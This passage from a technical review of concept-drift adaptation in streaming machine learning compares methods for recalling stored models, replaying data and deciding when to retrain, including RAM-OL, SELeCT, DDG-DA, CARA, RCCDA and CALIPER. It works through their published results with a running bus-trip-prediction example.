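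Storing summaries of old data takes the least space. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) describes a system that represents each concept with a compact "fingerprint" and compares it with new data to recognise when a concept returns. The system can then reuse the earlier classifier for that concept.

### Retrieving similar points at every update

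*Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation* (Du, 2025) presents RAM-OL, which adds a memory of recent data points to a small neural network that takes one training step per point. For each stored point, the memory holds the input $x$, the label $y$ and the values $h$ of the network's hidden layer. When a new label arrives, RAM-OL finds the stored points whose hidden values are closest to those of the new point, and takes one training step on all of them together. It then stores the new point and, if the memory is full, drops the oldest.

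The simple version adds the neighbours' average loss, times a constant, to the loss on the new point. The *gated* version minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\Bigl(\ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j\Bigr), \qquad w_j \propto e^{-d_j/\tau},$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on neighbour $j$, $d_j$ is its distance and $\tau$ sets how fast its weight falls with distance. It has three safeguards. A time limit excludes points beyond a certain age, a similarity rule drops any neighbour whose weight is below a set fraction of the largest, and $\alpha \leq 1$ keeps the neighbours from outweighing the new point. The similarity rule is weaker than it looks. It compares the neighbours only with one another, so the closest one always passes, however far away it is.

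Du tested RAM-OL on three classification streams. The networks had to predict whether an electricity price would rise, whether total electricity load would rise, and whether a flight would be late. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three runs.

| Stream | No memory | Simple retrieval | Gated retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity price | 83.8 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Electricity load | 64.7 | 71.8 | 70.5 |
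| Airline delays | 73.4 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

The large gain on electricity load is partly due to an unstable baseline, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.2 points across runs. Retrieval did not help on the airline stream, which Du attributes to noisy labels and weak drift. Retrieval also made training 1.4 to 2.3 times slower.

I see little here to show that the memory recalled earlier conditions.

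Removing the time limit did not change accuracy on the price stream, to four decimal places, probably because the memory was too short to hold any point old enough for the limit to exclude. A memory that always drops its oldest point cannot supply data from a condition that ended long ago. The gains may come from extra training on recent points, and Du did not test this by replaying randomly chosen ones.

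The price stream is also a poor test of adaptation. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), always repeating the previous label scores 85.3% on it, more than any version of RAM-OL. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (2013) had already warned that high accuracy on this dataset does not show that an adaptation method works.

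### When the inputs match but the relation differs

RAM-OL computes its hidden values from the inputs alone, so its neighbours may come from a different concept. Suppose the agency used the same method for regression, with squared error as the loss. The bridge has just closed, and a dry trip at nine o'clock takes 36 minutes. Its nearest neighbours are dry trips at nine over the open bridge, which took 30 minutes. With $\alpha = 1$, the prediction that minimises the loss is 33 minutes. The similarity rule does not exclude these neighbours because their inputs match the new trip's exactly. The time limit could exclude them, but it would also exclude them after the bridge reopens, when they would be useful.

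A distance over inputs and output, like the one in the power-plant system, would separate these trips, but it doesn't always work. Suppose trips on another route normally slow from 30 minutes at seven o'clock to 40 at eleven, but on market days early deliveries make them speed up from 40 minutes to 30. Departure times and trip times each have the same distribution on both kinds of day, so separate summaries of the two show no difference. A nine o'clock trip takes 35 minutes either way, so even a perfect match in both input and output can come from the wrong kind of day.

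A straight line fitted to equal numbers of trips from both kinds of day predicts 35 minutes at every hour and is off by 2.5 minutes on average. A line fitted to the wrong kind of day is off by 5 minutes. To choose the right line, the agency has to check which one better predicts several recent trips. If trip times vary by 3 minutes, the agency can identify the right line with a probability of 99.6% from five trips at hourly intervals from seven to eleven. It can't do so from five trips at nine o'clock, because both lines predict the same trip time at that hour.

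### Detecting a new concept and recognising an old one

Many systems for recurring concepts search their stored models only after a drift detector raises an alarm about the current one. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts*, Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2022) point out that a stored model can become the better choice without the current one becoming noticeably worse. If the bridge reopens during a week of erratic traffic, the closed-bridge model's errors may not rise enough to trigger an alarm, in which case the system never tries the open-bridge model.

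If the system searches its library of stored models at every point, noise makes it jump between them. Since each model keeps learning while it is in use, they all end up training on data from the wrong concept.

Their method, SELeCT, scores every stored model at every point but is slow to switch. Each model comes with a fingerprint of its concept, and its score follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{model } i \mid \text{recent data}) \propto P(\text{recent data} \mid \text{model } i)\; P(\text{model } i \mid \text{current model}).$$

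For the first factor, SELeCT measures how closely the fingerprint of the recent data resembles that of model $i$, and compares the result with the similarities it recorded while model $i$ was in use. The second factor comes from counts of past switches. Suppose eight of ten past closures ended with the bridge fully open and two with a single lane open. If the recent data have a likelihood of 0.3 under the full-opening model and 0.6 under the single-lane model, the scores are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the full-opening model scores higher even though the single-lane model fits the recent data better.

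SELeCT compares a model built from only the latest data with the stored ones. If it selects the new model, it adds that model to the library as a new concept, so the same comparison covers both new and returning concepts. SELeCT switches models only when another model's average score over recent points exceeds the current model's by a margin. The margin comes from the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance. But Halstead and colleagues set the permitted error probability to 0.75 in their experiments, so the formal guarantee means little. The margin is still useful in practice. On streams generated from random decision trees, removing it lowered the agreement between chosen models and true concepts from 0.94 to 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1.

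All the tests used classification streams built so that each concept appeared three times. The table shows kappa, a measure of accuracy corrected for chance, for four of the seven streams. FiCSUM uses the same kind of fingerprint but searches its library only after an alarm. The last column is for a system given the true concept after 100 points.

| Stream | No adaptation | FiCSUM | SELeCT | Told the concept |
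| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random decision trees | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Mosquito species | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Simulated air quality | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Contraception survey | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Recognizing returning concepts improved accuracy a lot only where the concepts were hard to relearn. Even on the mosquito data, an ensemble that cannot recall discarded models also reached 0.57.

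### Keeping stored data clean

If a detector reacts late, a stored segment can contain data points from two concepts. *Recall or Relearn?* measures how this affects accuracy on artificial streams whose concepts have the same inputs but conflicting labels. Using stored segments that lined up with the changes raised accuracy by 3.09 percentage points over starting from scratch. When each change fell 200 data points into a 500-point segment, using the segments lowered accuracy by 3.67 percentage points. Realigning them restored almost all of the gain.

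The paper's own method, MICE, splits the stream into segments at detected changes. It merges a new segment into a stored set only if that set predicts the segment's labels nearly as well as the segment's own data do. This kind of check would separate market days from ordinary ones. On 29 real streams, MICE averaged 83.8% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the same model using only the latest 1,000 points. A plain window of 3,000 points needed about 2.5 times less computation than a version of MICE and was more accurate on 21 of the 29 streams, but MICE had the higher average because it did much better on a few streams with sharp drift.

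A learner never detects a shift instantly, so some contamination is unavoidable. Gafni and colleagues show that even a little can add up if the learner reuses the same block of data indefinitely. Their algorithm, *Exposure-Capped Reuse*, therefore limits the use of each block. It pools the current data with every stored block whose mean is compatible, and each time a block contributes to an average of $W$ points, its exposure rises by $1/W$. Once the exposure reaches a limit, such as 4, the algorithm stops using the block. Newer blocks from later returns of the same concept take its place.

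Suppose a block of 100 closed-bridge trips includes 10 from before the closure. The block's mean is 0.6 minutes too low, so it adds $100 \times 0.6 / W$ minutes of error to each estimate that uses it. With an exposure limit of 4, the total error from the block can't go much above 240 minutes, however long the stream runs.

In simulations with four recurring values, the total error grew roughly as $T^{0.54}$, compared with $T^{0.73}$ for starting over and $T^{0.49}$ for perfect reuse. Gafni and colleagues also replayed readings from an electronic nose exposed to three concentrations of diacetyl, in shuffled order. Their algorithm had a lower total error than starting over, an exponentially weighted average or an ensemble of stored models.

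The compatibility test in the proof is very lenient. At an error level of 5%, it accepts a block after 1,000 points unless the means differ by about 38 standard errors. The agency would need about 1,700 trips under each condition before the test could distinguish an open bridge from a closed one. A practical version needs a stricter limit. For the sensor data, the researchers chose the algorithm's settings using data from earlier days. The algorithm tracks only a mean, but an engineer can apply it to the errors of an existing regression model, as Gafni and colleagues suggest for forecasting demand on cloud computers.

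### Replaying summaries in regression

*Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues, 2026) replaces stored points with *prototypes*, typical examples that each stand for many similar points. The points have no class labels to group them by, so the method has to create its own groups. The right output for a given input may also change over time.

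A small decision tree groups the inputs into regions with similar outputs, and each region's number serves as a "virtual label". A prototype algorithm adjusts existing prototypes as data arrive, adds new ones for unfamiliar patterns and removes those that have long gone unused. Each prototype keeps a real numerical output for training the final model, a neural network that predicts a probability distribution for the output. The network trains on new points mixed with prototypes selected to cover low, middling and high outputs.

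The method held only 117 to 809 prototypes after processing between 3,141 and 175,950 data points. To test forgetting, García-Santaclara and colleagues hid all points with outputs above the 70th percentile during the middle 30% of training, then measured how much the error on a test set rose. On solar farm data, the error rose by 259% with no replay, 23% with a memory of 1,000 raw points and 5% with prototypes making up 62.5% of the training data. At that setting, prototypes did better than raw points on ten of the eleven datasets in the published table, but on nine according to the text.

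These percentages exaggerate the advantage, because a model that starts out less accurate has less accuracy to lose. On the solar data, the mean squared errors while the high outputs were hidden were almost equal, at 0.0213 with prototypes and 0.0217 with raw points. Once the hidden data had returned, the version with no replay finished with the lowest error on eight of the eleven datasets, so it evidently relearned the data easily. A separate test on ten wind farms compared the method with CLeaR, an earlier system that stores raw points. The method had a lower prediction error on seven farms, but on two of the others its error was at least five times that of CLeaR's best version.

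Hiding high outputs tests whether a model retains what it learned about rare cases, but the process behind the data stays the same, so it doesn't test what happens when the bridge closes. The decision tree assigns groups from the inputs alone, so two trips with the same inputs get the same virtual label whether the bridge was open or closed. Replay would then train the model on both trip times for the same inputs.

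### Predicting which old data will be useful

All these methods need some data from the returning concept before they can recognise it. *DDG-DA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) is designed to choose suitable old data before the change, by learning how the distribution has moved in the past. The system treats each past retraining date as a training task. For each date, it calculates how similar every stretch of history then available is to each of several recent periods. A neural network turns these similarities into weights $q_i$ for the old points, and the system scores the weights by how well a model trained with them predicts the following period.

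Training a full forecasting model for every trial set of weights would be slow, so DDG-DA uses linear regression as a stand-in. Its coefficients have an exact formula,

$$\phi = (X^{T}QX)^{-1}X^{T}Qy,$$

where $Q$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights. The system can therefore calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the next period's error, and adjust the network accordingly. Once trained, the network supplies weights for whatever forecasting model the engineer prefers.

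Li and colleagues tested it on the electricity use (load) of 370 customers and on solar irradiance, retraining every seven days with up to a year of history. The load error is the total absolute error divided by total consumption, and the solar error is the mean absolute error. LightGBM is a widely used method based on decision trees, and GRU is a neural network for sequences.

| Weights on old data | Load, LightGBM | Load, GRU | Solar, LightGBM | Solar, GRU |
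| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.188 | 0.135 | 21.8 | 21.0 |
| Exponentially fading | 0.184 | 0.128 | 21.7 | 21.0 |
| DDG-DA | 0.162 | 0.125 | 18.8 | 20.2 |

With LightGBM, DDG-DA cut both errors by about 14% compared with equal weights. With GRU, most of the improvement on load came from just giving older data less weight. Switching from LightGBM to GRU also improved the load forecasts more than DDG-DA did.

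Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a 2024 classifier, learns from artificial data whose underlying causes change over time, so that it can predict drift by extrapolating trends. In the tests in *Recall or Relearn?*, it averaged 81.7% on the 29 real streams without tuning, while a related model that used only the latest 1,000 points averaged 83.3%.

DDG-DA assumes that the distribution of inputs hardly changes and that drift follows a pattern, such as the strong daily and yearly cycles in electricity use and sunshine. On four artificial regression streams whose coefficients jumped at random, it had no consistent advantage over simpler methods. It might learn to predict a bridge closure that happens every winter, but its weights would be wrong for an unannounced one.

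## What should trigger retraining?

Most systems retrain on a fixed schedule, when the average recent error passes a threshold, or when a drift detector fires. But even after a correct alarm, whether retraining is worth the resources depends on how much better the new model would be, and for how long.

Suppose retraining the bus model, including staff time and testing, is worthwhile for the agency only if it prevents more than 600 minutes of prediction error. Ignoring noise, the bridge closure adds 6 minutes of error to every trip, so retraining is worthwhile if the closure lasts more than 100 trips. A detector would raise the same alarm for a closure of 50 trips, even though retraining would not be worthwhile.

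The same figures allow a rough comparison of schedules and alarms. Say a lasting change of this size comes once every 10,000 trips. With a schedule of one retraining every $P$ trips, the old model stays in use for $P/2$ trips after a change on average, so the cost per trip is

$$\frac{600}{P} + \frac{6\,P}{2 \times 10{,}000}.$$

This is lowest at about 1,400 trips, at 0.85 minutes. A trigger that responds within 30 trips adds only 0.08 minutes per trip, and each false alarm adds another 0.06. The trigger is therefore better unless it raises 13 or more false alarms for every real change. But this calculation assumes that the agency can retrain after every alarm, and that a model trained right after an alarm is already good.

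### A test with budgets and delays

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) dropped both assumptions. Each of its 3,933 runs allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream. Training and deploying a new model takes time, and the old one keeps predicting in the meantime. In the main runs this delay was 11, 105 or 520 steps, and the system could not start another retraining until the delay ended.

The model was a linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients a little after each point. The artificial streams had 10,000 points, with a change halfway through. The real data were records of network traffic, some of it malicious, and of loans that borrowers might not repay. Dasari arranged these into streams of 50,000 points and added artificial drift.

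Dasari rejected three other real datasets, one of which shows why detecting a change is not enough to justify retraining. In this set of card payments, 190 of 428 inputs had clearly shifted by the second half, but a fraud model trained on the first half did not consistently get worse. Retraining would have gained little. ADWIN, the detector that compares older and newer errors in an adjustable window, still used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

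In half of the experimental conditions, the classifier also updated itself after every point, and the choice of trigger made no practical difference. Dasari counted a difference as practical if it exceeded 2 percentage points of accuracy and was large relative to its variation between streams. None of the 54 comparisons met both criteria. On the artificial streams, average accuracy after the change was 0.774 without retraining and between 0.771 and 0.772 with the three triggers.

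When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, 44 of the 54 comparisons showed a practical difference. Accuracy after the change on the artificial streams was:

| Trigger | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrain | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

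Retraining on a schedule clearly outperformed the reactive triggers after sudden and gradual changes. The reactive triggers did better when the concept switched every 1,000 steps, but that difference could be due to chance. On the network data, the schedule reached 0.884 after a sudden change, compared with 0.780 for the threshold and 0.618 for ADWIN, though there were only three versions of each real stream.

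### Why the reactive triggers lost

The threshold trigger fired when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions were wrong. With the shortest delay, it retrained the model an average of 11.7 times before the sudden change and never after it. Since 11.7 is also the average of the three budgets, it must have used its whole budget before the change in essentially every run. Its accuracy in those runs was 0.493, about the same as never retraining.

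The threshold was too close to the normal error rate, which Dasari measured as 23.8%. If errors are independent, the rate over 200 predictions varies by about 3 percentage points by chance, so the threshold was only one standard error above normal. At any given moment before the change, the error rate had roughly a 14% chance of exceeding it. A threshold of 35%, which Dasari also tried during calibration, would have been almost four standard errors above normal. It would still have detected the sudden change within about 80 steps, because the frozen model's error rate jumped to about 51%. The result of the comparison therefore reflects the poor placement of this threshold more than a weakness of thresholds in general.

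The threshold trigger worked better when retraining was slow. With the 520-step delay, its accuracy after a sudden change rose from 0.493 to 0.717, slightly above the schedule's overall average. The delay kept it from retraining again immediately, so it retrained only 3.7 times before the change and had some retrainings left for afterwards. A minimum wait between retrainings, like the one in alternating learners, should have the same benefit without slowing deployment, although Dasari did not test one.

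ADWIN, by contrast, fired too rarely, especially during gradual changes, when it used only 30% of its budget even with a frozen model. Its poor result after sudden changes may also be due to early alarms, which lead to a model trained mostly on old data. That model's error can stay high but steady, so ADWIN detects no further change, whereas a schedule retrains again regardless.

The design also favored the schedule. The schedule was set using the length of the stream, and the change always came at the midpoint, so about half of the retraining budget was always left at that point. With a budget of 5, the model was retrained every 2,000 steps. If the change had come at step 9,000, no scheduled retraining would have been in time to help.

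### How a delay uses up the budget

A system that retrains on a schedule can skip retrainings without anyone noticing. With a budget of 20 retrainings, Dasari's system was due to retrain every 500 steps. If each retraining takes 520 steps, the one that starts at step 500 is still running at step 1,000, so the system skips the retraining due then. It starts the next one at step 1,500 and skips the one due at step 2,000, and as this pattern repeats, only 10 of the 20 retrainings happen.

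In general, if the delay is $d$ and the planned interval is $P$, the actual interval is

$$P\left\lceil \frac{d}{P} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Lengthening the interval from 500 to 520 steps would allow 19 retrainings instead of 10. With a delay of 2,050 steps, which Dasari also tested, a 500-step schedule completes only four.

Even with the lost retrainings, increasing the delay from its shortest setting to 520 steps worsened the schedule's results by less than one percentage point after sudden and gradual changes. It worsened them by 4.9 points when the concept kept switching, because each new model was then out of date for about half the time it was needed.

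### Weighing staleness against the cost of retraining

Some methods put the cost directly into the decision. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a firm that predicts house prices. If the prices of studio flats change but all its customers ask about mansions, retraining gains little. They therefore measure how wrong the model has become near the inputs for which users want predictions. For a set of such queries $Q$, labelled data $D$ and a model $M$, the staleness cost is

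$$\Psi(Q, D, M) = \sum_{q \in Q}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\text{sim}(q,x)\;\ell(M,x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on a data point and $\text{sim}(q,x)$ is close to 1 when that point resembles the query and close to 0 when it does not. Their method, CARA, retrains when

$$\Psi(Q_t, D_t, M) - \Psi(Q_t, D_{\text{train}}, M) \geq \tau.$$

The subtraction removes the error the model already had on its training data. CARA chooses the $\tau$ that would have given the lowest total of staleness and retraining costs on past data. One variant applies the limit to the staleness accumulated since the last retraining, and the other searches for the best fixed schedule.

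The table shows the percentage by which each rule's total cost exceeded the lowest possible on three classification datasets, averaged over a range of retraining costs. The "immediate" rule retrains when the staleness in the current batch alone exceeds the cost of retraining.

| Dataset | CARA | Immediate rule | ADWIN | Never retrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity prices | 8.3 | 11.0 | 285.8 | 17.1 |
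| Flight delays | 6.1 | 9.0 | 86.4 | 141.1 |
| Forest cover | 26.4 | 25.6 | 73.6 | 188.9 |

ADWIN did badly here mostly because it retrained too often, 20 times on the electricity data compared with 2.4 for CARA. In Dasari's runs it retrained too rarely, so neither problem is inherent to the detector. The cost measure also favours CARA, because it is the staleness estimate that CARA minimises. Averaged over all retraining costs, ADWIN was more accurate than CARA on all three datasets, with the largest gap on forest cover (0.80 against 0.66).

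The immediate rule needs no fitting and was nearly as good as CARA on these data, but it can miss a lasting change. If the agency reviews its model every 20 trips, the closure adds 120 minutes of error per review, which is always below the retraining cost of 600, so the rule would never replace the old model. Adding up the staleness across reviews fixes this, since the total reaches 600 at the fifth review. For a single lasting change, retraining at that point keeps the sum of added error and retraining cost to at most about twice that of the best decision in hindsight.

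CARA can also trigger retraining when a new model would be no better. If traffic becomes more erratic, the model's error on new trips rises above its error on the training data, and the formula counts the difference as staleness even though it comes from noise.

### Forecasting whether a new model will pay off

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compare the model in use with the one that retraining would produce. They divide time into $T$ periods and minimise

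$$\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN},$$

where $R$ is the number of retrainings, $\ell_t$ the average loss in period $t$, $c$ the cost of one retraining, $e$ the cost of one unit of loss and $N$ the number of predictions per period. If the agency makes 1,000 predictions a week and retraining costs as much as 2,000 minutes of error, $\alpha$ is 2. One retraining is then worth the same as a 2-minute reduction in the average error for one week.

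The UPF method fits a simple regression to the performance of earlier models, based on when each model was trained, when it was used, the time between the two, and how far the average of the input data has moved recently. It uses this regression to forecast a range of total future costs with and without retraining now. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the forecast cost is lower with retraining than without. Using a high percentile guards against overly optimistic forecasts.

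They also derive a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If models trained one period apart never differ in loss by more than $L$, the best number of retrainings is at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$. This published limit is one too low, because it rules out retraining in every period even when retraining takes almost no resources and the data keep changing. The same proof gives a corrected limit of $T + 1 - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$. Over eight weeks with $\alpha = 2$ and slow drift of at most 0.05 minutes per week, the corrected limit allows at most two retrainings. A sudden closure raises $L$ to about 6 minutes, and the formula then sets no useful limit.

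UPF had the lowest total cost of the practical methods on six of seven classification datasets, though often by a small margin. On the electricity prices, with a low retraining cost ($\alpha = 0.1$), it retrained 2.5 times on average and had a total cost of 2.24. ADWIN's better setting had a total cost of 2.39, CARA's best variant 2.54, and the rule with perfect foresight 1.93 with 5.6 retrainings. With a high retraining cost, UPF's total was 2.69 and CARA's was 2.78. This gap of 0.09 means little, because the published totals for CARA and the perfect-foresight rule differ by 0.10 even though neither retrained, which should make their totals identical.

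The method suits drift that resembles past drift. It learns from only a handful of earlier models, and nothing in their record would help it predict an unannounced bridge closure. For regression, Regol and colleagues suggest replacing the bounded distribution they use for error rates with a log-normal one, but they report no experiments with it. Their conversion formulas also appear to contain errors. For a forecast loss with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard log-normal parameters are $v^2 = \ln(1 + \sigma^2/\mu^2)$ and $m = \ln\mu - v^2/2$.

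### Spending a budget without running out

A budget doesn't have to be a fixed number of retrainings that a few false alarms can exhaust. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, treat it as an allowance that builds up over time. Each update costs $\lambda$, the allowance is $\bar\lambda$ per step, and the system keeps track of its debt:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; Q_t + \lambda\pi_t - \bar\lambda\},$$

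where $\pi_t$ is 1 if the system updates the model and 0 otherwise. It updates when

$$V\hat G_t \geq \lambda Q_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 - \lambda\bar\lambda.$$

Here $\hat G_t$ is the estimated benefit of an update, and $V$ sets the weight of that benefit relative to the budget. In the experiments, the estimate combined the difference between the current loss and the lowest loss so far with the difference between the current loss and the previous one.

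Suppose an update uses 1 unit of budget and the allowance is 0.1 units per step. With no debt, the system updates if $V\hat G$ is at least 0.4. One update raises the debt to 0.9 and the threshold to 1.3. The threshold then falls back to 0.4 over the next nine steps if there are no more updates. Noise therefore can't cause a long run of updates. But if a sudden change raises $V\hat G$ to 5 and it stays there, the system makes six updates in a row before the debt is too high for another.

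Piaseczny and colleagues tested the rule on image and text classifiers, with no deployment delay. The table gives average accuracy in percent on PACS, a set of images in several styles. Drift introduced new styles, and every method could update on about 10% of steps.

| Drift | RCCDA | Fixed schedule | Loss threshold with budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden bursts | 72.8 | 65.1 | 67.4 |
| One slow change | 72.0 | 65.5 | 71.7 |
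| Repeated slow changes | 67.0 | 61.0 | 54.5 |
| Changes at random times | 73.0 | 55.3 | 58.4 |

Contrary to Dasari's ranking, a reactive rule can evidently beat a schedule after a sudden change if it doesn't waste its budget before the change. The two studies also define an update differently. RCCDA trains the existing model for some further steps, so a premature update does less harm than replacing the model would.

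The long-run budget guarantee assumes a perfect estimate of retraining's benefit, which would require knowing the next step's data. In regression, the practical estimate could also make the system keep retraining when updates cannot help. For example, if trips become permanently more variable, the current loss stays above the lowest one ever recorded, which continues to trigger updates.

### Energy

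*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) measured the energy used to keep three models up to date. One predicted disk failures, and the other two predicted failed jobs on computer clusters at Google and Alibaba. Retraining on a sliding window instead of the full history saved up to about 25% of the energy, with little effect on accuracy.

Retraining only when a detector fired saved another 44% of energy on the Alibaba data, 8% on the Google data and 6% on the disk data, compared with retraining on a schedule. These figures use the best of three detectors for each dataset, chosen afterwards. The detector that did best on the Google data completely missed the drift in the Alibaba data. The other two fired so often on the Google data that they used more energy than the schedule did. Running the detectors took less than 4% of the total energy, so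 the main harm from a bad detector is needless or missed retraining.

The amounts of energy were also tiny. The estimated saving for the Alibaba model over a year is about 1 megajoule (0.28 kilowatt-hours), roughly what an electric kettle uses in eight minutes. For models of this size, staff time and the risk of deploying a faulty model are better reasons to avoid unnecessary retraining. Energy matters more when training takes days on many processors.

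### Changes that affect only part of the data

An average over all predictions can hide a local change. Suppose a tenth of the city's trips cross the bridge and prediction errors have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The closure raises the average error on bridge trips by 6 minutes, but the citywide average by only 0.6. A detector that triggers when the average error rises by four standard errors would need 400 trips to detect the closure from the citywide average, but only about 40 if it monitored bridge trips separately, since about four of those 40 would cross the bridge.

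*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by grouping similar inputs into clusters and running a separate ADWIN detector on the errors in each. Only the detection is local, because when any detector fires, the system refits the whole model on the current and previous batches of data. A local update, such as replacing one branch of a regression tree, would leave the rest of the model unchanged.

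They tested the method on three classification and two regression datasets. The regression tasks were to predict aerofoil noise and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. The method used up to 75% fewer points in retraining than refitting on a sliding window after every batch. They report that nonlinear regression models kept a competitive $R^2$ with far fewer updates.

The cluster method's advantage over a single global ADWIN is less clear. With random forests on the classification data, accuracy was 78.6% for the cluster method, 77.0% for the global detector and 80.5% for the sliding window. The cluster method retrained on 3,933 points and the global detector on 1,649. The global version refitted on only the current batch, so the cluster method's higher accuracy may come from the additional training data rather than from local detection. The drift also came from reordering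 ordinary datasets so that one cluster followed another. The relation between inputs and output never changed, so these tests don't show how the method would handle a bridge closure.

### When true values arrive late

All the error-based triggers need the true values, which arrived promptly in the experiments so far. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes how to run tests with delayed values. The learner holds each input in a queue until its true value arrives, then scores the prediction it made when the input came in. Scoring a later prediction would give the model credit for what it had learned in the meantime.

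When true values arrive late, the alarm is delayed by the same amount. Suppose a detector needs six errors to detect the bridge closure, and a new model takes 10 trips to train and deploy. The old model makes 16 bad predictions if values arrive immediately and 36 if they arrive 20 trips late. In both cases, the new model is trained on only six trips from after the closure.

The delay also causes a problem after the new model is deployed. For the next 20 trips, the incoming errors still come from the old model's predictions. A trigger that doesn't record which model made each prediction will attribute them to the new one and may start another retraining. For bus trips, the delay also depends on the value being predicted, which is usually not true of class labels. Quick trips finish first, so the earliest data after a closure understates its effect.

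Longer label delays don't always make the overall result worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tests a system that can raise an alert or restore an earlier model instead of retraining. On INSECTS, a stream of insect-sensor data, the system's net benefit was higher with labels 800 steps late than with immediate labels, though other results showed the opposite. Avoiding early retraining was not enough to make the system better overall. On five streams with known changes, it retrained less often before the first change than a simpler version did, but it matched or exceeded that version's net benefit on only one.

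Detectors that use only the inputs, like those in the energy study, don't have to wait for prediction errors. But they cannot detect a closure that leaves departure times and rainfall unchanged. An agency could use them for early warning of unfamiliar conditions and rely on the prediction errors, which arrive later, to detect real drift.

### What to retest for regression

Dasari's finding that point-by-point updates make the trigger irrelevant is the riskiest to apply to regression. It depends on an update rule that forgets old data quickly enough. On the simulated turbine series, OS-ELM updated at every point but was hardly better around a sudden change than a model that was never updated. Gradient updates also behave differently in regression. With the usual squared loss, a trip that is 60 minutes late shifts the coefficients ten times as much as one that is 6 minutes late, whereas the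 loss in Dasari's classifier limits the effect of any single mistake.

The ranking of schedules and triggers could also change in regression. A wrong class counts as one mistake however large the shift, which limits the error that builds up before the next scheduled retraining, whereas regression errors grow with the size of the shift. A fast trigger should therefore help more after a large shift, provided its threshold suits the normal spread of the errors. That spread may vary. For instance, if rush-hour trips are always harder to predict, a threshold based on the daily average would fire every morning.

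The agency could test this as it would calibrate a detector, by replaying its records with simulated closures of several sizes at many dates. Every trigger should have the same retraining budget, a minimum wait between retrainings, and the real delays in receiving true values and deploying a model. The test should also include a model that updates after every trip and never retrains. To compare the results, the agency has to decide how much errors of different sizes matter. If a 12-minute error makes passengers miss a connection and a 6-minute error doesn't, the average error in minutes is the wrong measure.

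## How much new data is needed before retraining?

After an alarm, the agency can retrain at once on a handful of trips, which fits the model largely to noise, or wait for more data while the outdated model keeps making predictions. Suppose the bus model has $p = 4$ coefficients, its inputs follow normal distributions and trip times vary by $\sigma = 3$ minutes. A least-squares fit to the first $n$ trips after the closure then adds an expected squared error of

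$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1}$$

to every later prediction. With six trips this is 36 squared minutes, which is as bad as the old model with its 6-minute error. With 10 trips it is 7.2, and with 40 it is 1.0.

If the agency can retrain only once during a closure of $H$ trips, the total error is lowest when it waits for about

$$n = p+1+\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\sqrt{p\,(H-p-1)}$$

trips, where $\Delta$ is the old model's error. That means 37 trips for a closure of 1,000 trips, but only 15 for a closure of 100. A model with 40 coefficients would need 139 trips in the longer closure. The right amount therefore depends on the model and on how long the new conditions will last, which the agency doesn't know.

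The choice matters much less if the agency can retrain often. Retraining after 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 640 trips gives a total of about 650 squared minutes over the 1,000 trips, compared with 2,400 for a single retraining at the best moment. But seven retrainings may be too many if each one takes days or uses up a limited budget.

### How CALIPER decides

*When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) presents CALIPER, which estimates from the data alone when there is enough to retrain. It is designed for forecasting, where each data point is a set of $d$ measurements, such as the sensor readings in a chemical plant, and the model predicts later readings. CALIPER relies on *state dependence*, the tendency of similar readings to be followed by similar readings.

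When a detector raises an alarm, CALIPER starts a new window. It rescales the measurements and pairs each reading with the one that followed it. The latest pair serves as a test, and the earlier pairs are the reference data. Let $r_i$ be the distance from the test reading to reference reading $i$, divided by the mean of these distances. Each reference pair gets the weight

$$w_i = e^{-\theta r_i}.$$

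All pairs count equally at $\theta = 0$, but only the closest pairs matter at $\theta = 16$, the highest of the seven values CALIPER tries.

Before going further, CALIPER checks that there are enough close pairs. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted points that would give a weighted average the same variance:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

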